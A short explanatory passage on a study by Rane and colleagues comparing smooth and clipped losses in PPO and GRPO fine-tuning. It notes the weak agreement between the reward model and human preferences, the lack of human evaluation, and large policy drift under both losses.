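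Neither result provides much evidence about human preferences. The reward model agreed with people on only 60% to 61% of pairs, even in its training data, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the reward model's own scale, the PPO improvement of 0.305 means a 58% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Rane and colleagues didn't evaluate the finished models with human judges or a separate benchmark.

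The smooth loss didn't keep the policy close to the old one either. Under GRPO, the average size of log r stayed mostly between 5 and 13 with both losses. Even a value of 5 means that a token's probability changed by a factor of about 150, far beyond the limit of either method. Rane and colleagues identify this accumulated drift, rather than the sharpness of the boundary, as the main unsolved problem.
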